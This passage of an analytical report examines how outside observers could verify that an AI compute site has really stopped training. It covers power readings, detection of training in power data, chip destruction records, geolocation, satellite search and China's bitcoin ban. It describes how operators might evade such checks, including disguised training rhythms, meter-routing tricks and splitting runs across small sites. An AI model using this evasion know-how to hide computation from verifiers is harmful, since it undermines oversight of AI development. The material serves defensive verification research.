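Power per chip includes the chip's share of its server's power. Cooling overhead is the ratio the previous section called PUE. To be sure of an upper limit, the observer should use the lowest plausible value for both and assume that none of the remaining power goes to lights or other tenants.

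A 100 MW site whose load has fallen to 2 MW could still run 2,000 H100-equivalents, using Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of 1 kilowatt each and making no allowance for cooling. An overhead factor of 1.2 lowers the limit to about 1,670, and a factor of 1.4 lowers it to about 1,430.

The next step is to convert chips into computation. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at its peak, and training might achieve 40% of that. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is:

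*2,000 chips × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP*

After a 98% fall in a site's power use, the remaining power could still run enough chips to perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, twice the level at which one draft international agreement would prohibit a training run. Even with a cooling overhead of 1.4, the chips could perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the fall in power does not by itself show that training has ended.

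How far the load must fall to rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP depends on how long the run may last. Excluding cooling, about 960 H100-equivalents drawing just under 1 MW could finish it in 30 days. About 80 could finish it in a year, drawing about 80 kW, less than a thousandth of the site's original load. Lighting and cooling in a large empty building could easily use that much.

The choice of limit matters just as much. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would prohibit training only above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The 2,000 chips would need about 40 years to reach that limit, so under either proposal the same power figures would be strong evidence that the site could no longer violate it on its own.

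Newer, more efficient chips raise the upper limit on how much computing a site could be running on a given amount of power. If the owner had replaced its hardware with chips that needed only half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 2 MW could run 4,000 H100-equivalents. An observer who does not know which chips are inside has to assume they are the most efficient ones the owner could have bought.

### How tightly power limits undeclared computation

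The calculation above assumes a fixed amount of computing per watt. Wasil and colleagues expected a reasonably accurate energy reading to yield an approximate FLOP count, but cautioned that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers multiplying the chips' measured power by their energy efficiency to estimate computing, but warns that efficiency depends in complex ways on power draw and other conditions.

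Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much undeclared computing could go undetected because of this uncertainty. In their set-up, an operator declares a computing job, and an outside verifier reads how much energy the machine used in the same period. The verifier raises an alarm only if the reading is higher than the declared job could have needed.

The energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In tests on an A100, 16-bit operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, a picojoule being a trillionth of a joule. The chip's background power could vary by about 41 watts. The cheapest operation that the researchers allowed for in undeclared work cost 0.51 picojoules. These figures give a first limit:

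*undeclared operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared job's energy + uncertainty in background energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation*

Undeclared work is also limited by time, because it has to fit into whatever time the declared job leaves free. A bigger declared job brings more uncertainty about energy but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet, when the declared job uses 42% of the machine's capacity and leaves 58% of the time free. An A100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the undeclared 8-bit work done in that time could reach 0.58 × 2, or 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the whole period in the declared 16-bit format.

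The bound of 1.16 therefore means that, in the worst case, meter readings cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's full declared-format capacity. Nobody has shown that an operator could reach this upper limit, which combines several worst cases that may not be possible together. In a practical trial, the researchers ran undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the alarm level, so the true worst case lies between 41% and 116%.

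The bound holds only if the meter is accurate and beyond the operator's control, and if the declared job really ran in its declared format. A power reading cannot confirm the second condition. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the supply cable would also register cooling and power conversion, which the researchers expect to make the bound looser. They do not give a bound for a whole facility.

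The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier can rerun the declared job on its own hardware, knows the chip's operating conditions, and can assume that any undeclared work resembles two workloads the researchers measured. An outsider would have none of these advantages, and no deployable method yet exists for observing the chip's clock speed, which is one of those operating conditions.

When a cluster has supposedly stopped, its declared job is zero, so the only remaining uncertainty is about background power. The formula then gives a bound of about 0.26. If the chips are powered but said to be idle, about a quarter of their capacity could therefore be in use without showing up in the total energy reading. Chips with no power have no background draw, so a reading near zero is much stronger evidence that the cluster has stopped than a reading that matches what idle chips would use.

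### Detecting the rhythm of training

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses the same kind of meter to try to determine what sort of work is running. It relies on the once-a-second rhythm described in the first section. The rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so the paper adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

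The method was tested on simulated five-minute samples of a site's power readings. The site's main job was training in half the samples and answering users' requests in the other half, and every sample also included eight smaller background jobs. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of samples without a main training run, the method detected every undisguised run when the rhythm of their power use drifted moderately, and 96% at the largest drift. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

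The researchers also simulated operators who tried to avoid detection in eight different ways. The method still caught at least 95% of samples in 43 of the 46 settings tested. The strongest evasion hid training in 73% of five-minute samples, but it worked less well over longer periods. The method flagged 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand per run. About one run in seven, by the paper's rounding, escaped detection for the whole day. Nearly all of those would have stayed hidden however long the verifier watched, because the method failed for the same reason each time.

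In a small training experiment, the strongest form of evasion also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. If the same were true at the 2 MW site, the 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that its chips could perform in a month would achieve about as much as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of ordinary training. But the model in the experiment had 30 million parameters, and how much extra computation a leading model would need is unknown.

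The study's main weakness is that its readings were simulated rather than taken from a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers have not checked their model of a site answering users against measured power. Other activities can also produce a rhythm similar to training, including large batches of requests and the chips' own power controls. This similarity matters less for checking a shutdown than for distinguishing training from permitted work, since most loads that resemble training would also show that chips were running at a supposedly closed site.

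The method needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection in the simulation fell to 33%, and the 15-minute averages in ordinary utility data would erase the rhythm completely. The paper assumes a tamper-evident meter that the verifier installs and owns. An outside observer has no right to install one, so the owner would have to allow it, or the utility would have to fit a meter on its own side of the connection and share the data. If the site also generates power, the observer would also need readings from those generators, and only the owner could give access to them.

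## Tracing chips that were destroyed, sold or moved

A meter reading near zero is good evidence that no chips are running at a site, but the reading would be the same whether the owner had shredded the chips, sold them or moved them to another building.

Shredding chips that still work is expensive. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, tracked 56 Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. At that price, about $30,000 each, the 10,000 chips in the opening example would be worth $300 million. Used chips would probably fetch less in a market without export bans, but the owner would still lose a lot of money by shredding them. An observer should therefore start out doubtful of a claim that working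 chips were shredded, and ask for strong evidence.

### The records that each step leaves

| What happens to the chips | Records | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers remove them from the racks | Work orders and the owner's equipment register | The owner and its contractors |
| The owner sells them at home | An invoice, a line in the accounts, and sometimes a lender's public notice | Buyer and seller, though anyone can read the notice and a listed company's accounts |
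| The owner exports them | A customs declaration and any export licence | Customs officials and, for some countries, subscribers to trade databases |
| The owner stores them | A warehouse contract and an insurance policy | The owner, the warehouse and the insurer |
| A recycler takes them | An intake list, a certificate and, for waste sent abroad, shipment papers | The owner, the recycler and sometimes an environmental regulator |
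| A contractor shreds them | A list of serial numbers, a certificate, a weighbridge ticket and perhaps a video | The owner, the contractor and anyone they choose to show |

Most of these records are private, except for lenders' notices. In the United States, a lender that accepts equipment as security for a loan normally files a public notice, and amends or ends it when the borrower sells the equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some companies have pledged their computing clusters as security. But the notice may describe the equipment only in general terms, and the lender would also end it if the borrower repaid the loan. A listed company's accounts have a similar weakness, because they usually combine chips with other equipment.

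Exported chips are easier to trace. The United States forbids the sale of Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell chips to China and licenses sales of the weaker H20 and the H200 case by case. C4ADS used trade data from 2022 to 2025 to find $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only chips named in the records, so its totals are a minimum. Some of the most valuable entries lacked weight, freight or insurance costs. C4ADS traced the largest share of the trade to companies with opaque ownership, whose names on a customs form may not show who ends up with the chips.

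A company that sells used chips to another company in the same country leaves no customs record. The Basel Convention, a treaty on waste shipments, covers chips exported as scrap. Since January 2025, it has required the importing country's consent for all electronic waste traded between its members. But the United States is not a member, and working equipment sold for reuse generally does not count as waste.

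### Erasing data is not disabling a processor

Companies that retire computers usually worry about the data on them, and the standards reflect this. The main American guidance is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the agency revised in September 2025. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, and has three levels:

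- *Clear* overwrites or resets the storage that a user can reach, which protects against simple recovery tools.
- *Purge* protects against laboratory recovery, and may leave the device fit for reuse.
- *Destroy* makes recovery infeasible and leaves the device unable to store data.

Even the strictest level concerns storage. An AI chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so an owner has little need to damage the chip to protect the data it held. A company could shred every storage drive in a building, obtain an accurate sanitisation certificate, and sell every AI chip in working order. Permanently disabling a processor requires breaking the silicon or its connections beyond repair. An observer should check that a certificate identifies the processors and states that the contractor destroyed them.

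The word "recycled" is no substitute. Recyclers certified under R2, a common industry standard, may test and resell equipment that still works.

### What evidence of destruction rules out

A list of serial numbers commits the owner to a claim about particular chips. The manufacturer can check that the chips exist and that it sold them to that owner. The list alone does not show that the chips were destroyed, but if the owner publishes it, anyone who later finds one of them for sale or in use can refute the claim.

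Auditors also need to know whether a serial number really belongs to the equipment in front of them. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men over servers diverted to China. The prosecutors allege that the men misled auditors about which hardware was present, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips contain a cryptographic key that can confirm a chip's identity, but only while the chip still works, so an auditor would have to use the key before the chip is shredded.

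A recycler's certificate adds the word of a second party, which could lose business or be sued if it lied. But the owner pays the recycler, and the recycler knows only what it received. A genuine video shows that something was shredded, but rarely which chips or how many the owner kept.

Scrap weight is better at exposing a false claim of destruction than at confirming a true one. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers weighing about 163 tonnes. If a company says it shredded all the servers whole but the weighbridge recorded 40 tonnes, either the claim or the record is wrong. A reading of 163 tonnes is weaker evidence that the chips were destroyed, because most of a server's weight is metal casing, cooling parts and cables, and removing the chips before shredding would change the total little.

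A random sample can do more. An auditor picks serial numbers from the owner's list, finds those chips, confirms their identity and watches the contractor destroy them. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes none of them is roughly:

*chance of missing the problem = (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>*

If the company has kept 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, a sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has kept only 100, the auditor would need to sample about 450 for the same chance. In the terms of the first section, finding no missing chips in a sample of 44 gives a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of full destruction over the company having kept a tenth of the chips.

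The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses the sample, that the owner cannot predict the choice, and that the remaining chips are shredded under the same supervision. It also covers only chips on the list. An outside observer has no right to run such a check, and nobody can run it after the chips are shredded. An outsider can only ask whether an independent auditor drew a sample beforehand, and how large it was.

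### Counting all the chips in the world

The records of one company cannot show whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere. For that, an observer can start with world production and subtract what is already known:

*chips produced = chips located + chips destroyed + chips unaccounted for*

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' research and press reports, then divides them among owners. The July 2026 count used these data, and 15.7 million of its 20.2 million chips had a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. They expected researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for".

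The figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference between the two units is large for newer hardware. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. An observer who confused the units could miscount by more than a million chips.

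The remainder also depends on what counts as "located":

| Test applied to the 20.2 million | Passes | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI has identified the building | About 3 million (15%) | About 17 million |
| Epoch AI has identified the owning company | 15.7 million | 4.5 million |
| Researchers could probably trace the owner | About 19 million | About 1 million |

Only the first row is about location. Epoch AI's ownership data count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so they do not show who is using the chips either.

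More of the world's AI chips have now been located. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that by July Epoch AI had mapped sites with a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Some of those sites were still under construction, so the share in operation may have been smaller. By December, Epoch AI estimated that its coverage had risen to 46%.

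The latest ownership data run to the end of 2025, when Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The world's stock has grown since, and Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, the stock would have grown from 20.2 million at the end of 2025 to about 33 million by mid-2026. The amount without a named owner would have risen from 4.5 million to about 7 million if its share of the total stayed the same.

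Nobody has good data on the destroyed chips in the equation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly account for retirements, because most chips are recent and Epoch AI expects retirements to have little effect on the total. If the company in the opening example destroyed its 10,000 chips, Epoch AI's cumulative total would still include them. Subtracting them would change the 2025 total by only 0.05%, far too little to confirm the claim.

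Errors in the other terms are much bigger. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated both the "other" category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as much as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten expected to remain untraced.

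Smuggling adds more uncertainty. In early April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's computing power, excluding smuggled chips, and thought smuggling was unlikely to involve the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the largest American companies. It added smuggling estimates to the ownership data at the end of that month. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* reports that by November Epoch AI estimated that about two million advanced chips had entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware, which Tom's Hardware converts to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods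 to estimate China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

Trained models occasionally contain clues about the chips used to train them. Fernholz reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published weights of several Chinese models that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. These signs are evidence that such chips were in use, but they don't show where, and Fernholz notes that the chips could have been in a data centre outside China.

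Even the smallest remainder in the table is far larger than a cluster that would matter. One million H100-equivalents would make 100 clusters like the one in the opening example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a laboratory with that much could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and that Meta's main AI laboratory was using about that amount in December 2025. The draft treaty in the first section would monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. World totals can therefore put a rough ceiling on hidden computing power, but they cannot show that a particular company is hiding none.

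### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can answer messages over a network can give evidence of its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has five steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a device holding that chip's key.
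4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
5. Other servers repeat the check from other places, and the chip must be where all the resulting circles overlap.

The radius of each circle follows from the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

*distance ≤ 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Each millisecond of delay therefore means the chip could be up to 150 km further away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km, which rules out China but not Kuala Lumpur. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit to 300 km, but a cautious verifier would not assume that the whole route was fibre.

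The delay in a chip's reply to a server sets only a maximum distance between them, so it can prove that the chip is nearby but not that it is far away. Slow equipment and indirect cables lengthen the round trip, so a chip next door can produce the same delay as one on another continent.

The method also depends on protecting the key. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They expect the check to require new chips, or a second processor added to existing ones, with better tamper protection than chips had in 2024.

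If a chip on a destruction list replies and its key is secure, the owner has not destroyed it. The reply also shows that the chip is working, and roughly where it is. A chip that doesn't reply may be in pieces, in a warehouse, on a network with no outside connection, or running without the software that answers. If only one working chip in ten normally replied, silence would be about 1.1 times as likely from a destroyed chip as from a working one, which is almost no evidence of destruction. Silence would be stronger evidence if the chip had replied every day for a year and its owner had a duty to keep it connected, but even then the owner might only have switched it off.

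American lawmakers have proposed location checks to combat chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled chips before they go abroad. Exporters would have to report promptly to the government, though not to the public, if they learned that a chip was not where it should be or that someone had tampered with it. The requirement would apply to exports, so it would do little to trace chips that an American company retired and resold at home.

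Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that uses signal delay and other data to locate chips, and that it would offer it first for Blackwell chips. Data-centre operators choose whether to install it, so an operator who wanted to hide a move could decline. Any operator who did install it would share the results with Nvidia, not with campaign groups or journalists.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

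Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres because a training run can be distributed among many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. If splitting a 100,000-chip run among 20 such sites raised its cost by 30%, a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

They add that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors who had to visit every large data centre would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips. Some would be military or intelligence sites that no government would willingly open.

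The supply chain is also narrow. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for making AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. A register could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then each sale, move and destruction. It would replace the uncertain world totals and give the serial number and last known owner of every missing chip.

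Such a register would not automatically cover the millions of chips already sold. Their share of total computing power would shrink quickly as new chips were sold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold in a register's first year would provide about 60% of all the computing power sold by the end of that year. But the older chips would still exist, and a cluster of 10,000 of them would be as powerful as before.

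It is also hard to decide which chips to register. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in American export controls, but warn that developers might one day pool large numbers of gaming chips for training. They recommend monitoring data centre construction as well as chips, and consider chip tracking the more reliable method only where a state might deliberately cheat.

The register would help outside observers only if its keeper published enough of it to check, and chip makers and their customers would probably object to revealing their sales. Governments with full access would still have to find the chips already in circulation when the register began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, governments would need to do this search only once, when the agreement took effect.

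## Whether removed chips are running at an undeclared site

The company in the opening example could prove that its old building is empty while all 10,000 chips run in another town. The completeness check is meant to rule out such a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a separate goal, in which a verifier has to establish that nobody has a hidden AI data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips that could be used to break the rules. It counts satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Most of those methods need the cooperation of the owner or its government, so an outside observer often has little besides satellite images.

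An observer looking for ten thousand removed H100s knows that they draw about 10 MW wherever they run, and that they can't have started at a new site before they left the old one. But many sites would fit that description, so the chips are hard to find.

### How the signs fade with size

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten considered sites of four sizes. Their detailed account of cooling equipment starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the first row below scales its figures up tenfold.

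| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | About ten times the plant of a 10 MW site | Other large data centres, the biggest cryptocurrency mines and smelters |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large plant of water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus mines, factories, large hospitals and universities |
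| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial electricity customers in the United States alone |

A 10 MW site stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for the size of the building. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, cooling towers serve 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres but only 3% of smaller ones.

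Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would normally have air-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller plant on a small building unremarkable and a set of cooling towers anomalous. But central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, and the figure for cooling towers is the same. Their contrast therefore holds only if an analyst can tell the tall ground-level towers of a 10 MW site from the smaller rooftop units on some commercial buildings.

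A site with 100 H100-equivalents lacks even that kind of clue, because its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. Pilz and Heim put only 70% confidence in their estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and thought it was probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer, but could not tell from the size of the load that the customer was running AI chips.

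Observing a site from closer range helps only to a limited extent. Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail than satellites can, but the images show only its exterior, and a foreign government can bar them from its airspace. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling equipment, even underground, but somebody has to place them near the building. Koopmanschap and Barten class them as tools for confirming a suspicion, not for searching.

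### With and without deliberate concealment

The 10 MW threshold, below which detection becomes much harder, applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If owners are hiding their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Their only upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster is the total number of chips that researchers probably could not trace to an owner, roughly one million. They say the effects of concealment are poorly studied and very uncertain.

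A site can also go unnoticed even if its owner does not try to hide it. Epoch AI, as quoted by 404 Media, warns that some data centres are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It adds that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power.

The likelihood ratio shows how much size matters. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that none of the removed chips are running elsewhere. The observer then searches the country and finds nothing. The detection chances here are invented:

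- If the worry is a 10 MW site that the search had a 90% chance of finding, the ratio is 10. The odds rise to 40 to 1, or about 98%.
- If the worry is a 1 MW site holding a tenth of the chips, and the search had a 10% chance of finding it, the ratio is about 1.1. The odds rise to 4.4 to 1, or about 82%.

An unsuccessful search is good evidence that the company did not move the whole cluster to one building, but almost no evidence against the company having kept a tenth of the chips.

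### The study behind the 10 MW threshold

The claim that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 MW rests on one project, the *Data Center Classifier*, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program sorts images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

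Four sites are too few to establish how well the method works below 10 MW, because a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is the cautious end of it.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were in the sample. A classifier with a true success rate of 80% would find all of them about 11% of the time if there were ten, but almost never if there were 50. This matters for a shutdown claim because finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 5 if the method catches 80% of sites and 100 if it catches 99%.

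Such a test also includes only data centres that somebody had already located. Success on these is weak evidence that the method would find sites whose owners want to keep them secret, because those sites may look different.

A search of a whole country also needs very few false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a scan of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads to check by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend satellite images as a first filter. They also acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible below that. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods than open researchers.

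### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Nobody has yet tried to verify a large AI shutdown from outside, but bitcoin mining offers a similar case. The Chinese government banned mining in June 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, tracked what happened from abroad. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer earns new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate. For the whole network, it is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10<sup>18</sup> guesses.

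| Month | China's reported share of the world's hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July 2021 | 0% |
| August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The figures up to April 2021 come from *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), and the share for June comes from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). China was the world's second-largest mining country again in September 2021, the first month after the two zeros, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Its share then stayed near 20% until January, according to TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban*. The Cambridge report came seven months after the zeros were first published in October 2021. At that time they looked like proof that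 the ban had worked, and *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) said that declared mining in mainland China had effectively ceased.

The Centre could not see the machines, so it relied on mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and divide the rewards. Four pools, which together handled about 37% of the network's computing power, reported where their miners appeared to be connecting from. A miner who connected through a server in another country could appear to be in that country.

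The Centre considers this a moderate problem in normal times. A distant server delays a miner's results, which costs money, so even miners who use an intermediary have a reason to choose one nearby. The ban gave Chinese miners a much stronger reason to appear to be abroad. The Centre thinks many of them probably kept mining in secret through foreign servers, then went back to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. It considered a real recovery on that scale within one month unlikely, because finding or building so many untraceable sites takes time.

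The published figures support this explanation. The Centre's numbers for the United States imply a world total of about 121 EH/s in August, and its numbers for China imply about 137 EH/s in September. The whole network grew by about 16 EH/s, but China's reported hashrate grew by 30.5 EH/s. The other 14.5 EH/s must either have been running in August but counted under another country, or have replaced machines that stopped elsewhere that month.

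The October post that reported the zero also gave reason to doubt it. In it, Rauchs noted that Ireland and Germany had 4.7% and 4.5% of the world's mining in August, with little or no evidence of real growth there, and suspected that miners were routing their connections through the two countries. Together, these shares were about 11 EH/s, or roughly a third of what appeared in China a month later.

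Much of the initial halt was probably real. The network's total hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown, and reached its low of 57.5 EH/s on 27 June. But the total could not show where the later recovery took place, since a machine adds the same amount wherever it runs. Chinese miners were also used to moving their equipment. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 15% to 61% during the 2020 rainy season, as miners moved there for cheap hydroelectric power.

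Bitcoin mining continued in China even though the authorities had powers to enter buildings, which no outside observer has. In April 2026 Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* reported an industry estimate that China had 12% of the world's hashrate, the third-largest share. With the network at 953 EH/s, that is about 114 EH/s, nearly three times China's hashrate in June 2021 according to the Cambridge figures. Electricity use has grown by less, because newer machines make more guesses with the same amount of power.

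### What AI lacks that bitcoin had

Anyone can estimate bitcoin's total computing rate from public data. The network adds a block of transactions each time a miner solves the puzzle, and it publishes a number, the difficulty, that determines how many guesses a solution takes on average:

*total hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2<sup>32</sup> ÷ average seconds between blocks*

If a tenth of the world's Bitcoin miners stopped, blocks would arrive more slowly until the difficulty adjusted. This is how the Cambridge researchers knew that computing had stopped in June 2021, whatever the location data showed. AI has no equivalent check, because training runs add nothing to a public ledger and world totals for AI computing are estimated from chip sales, which don't change when chips are switched off. If AI training appeared to fall to zero after a similar ban, an observer might have no independent total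 to compare that with.

Miners also have to contact the network to be paid, and the pools can observe that contact, but the owner of an AI site can finish a training run without contacting anyone outside its own sites.

Mining was harder to police in one respect, though, because each machine guesses on its own, so a thousand small sites can mine about as well as one large one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance identified small, scattered operations as one of the main ways miners escaped the ban. AI training has traditionally needed its chips in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to exchange updates several times a second as the model's weights change. If that requirement weakens, developers could also hide AI training by spreading it across many small sites.

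### Distributed training and the smallest site that matters

Distributed training splits one run among sites that may be far apart. Newer methods let each site compute for longer before exchanging results with the others, so the connections between sites can be much slower. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its system, Decoupled DiLoCo, reached its training result more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation methods, without special new networks between sites.

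*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies two forms of multi-site training, with very different consequences for an observer. In one, a large cloud company links several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over about a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 MW each. Each site would be far larger than the minimum size that satellites can detect.

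In the other form, many small participants pool their chips over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way, and warns that the largest runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI found that such training was growing about twentyfold a year and was technically feasible at the scale of leading models, but thought decentralised developers were unlikely to assemble that much computing power this decade.

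That forecast is less reassuring about a ban than about what developers will do while large data centres are legal. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres only if nothing restricts them, and conclude that enforcing a prohibition may require monitoring even relatively small data centres.

How small a site an observer needs to detect depends on the rule. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take a year on about 80,000 H100-equivalents, using the same assumptions as the earlier electricity calculation. If all the chips had to be in one building, that building would draw about 80 MW, and an observer could ignore anything much smaller. If several sites can share the work, a 1 MW building may be part of a violation, and finding one would not show how many others there were.

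Some proposals already set thresholds far below 1 MW. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by the institute behind the draft treaty described earlier, keeps the registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents but adds a limit on total chip memory because of distributed training. At one kilowatt each, 16 H100-equivalents draw about 16 kilowatts, less than a fifth of what the smallest site analysed by Koopmanschap and Barten draws. No search from outside could reliably find a 16-kilowatt site.

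A company that only wants to run a finished model can use separate groups of chips to serve different users, so it doesn't need distributed training.

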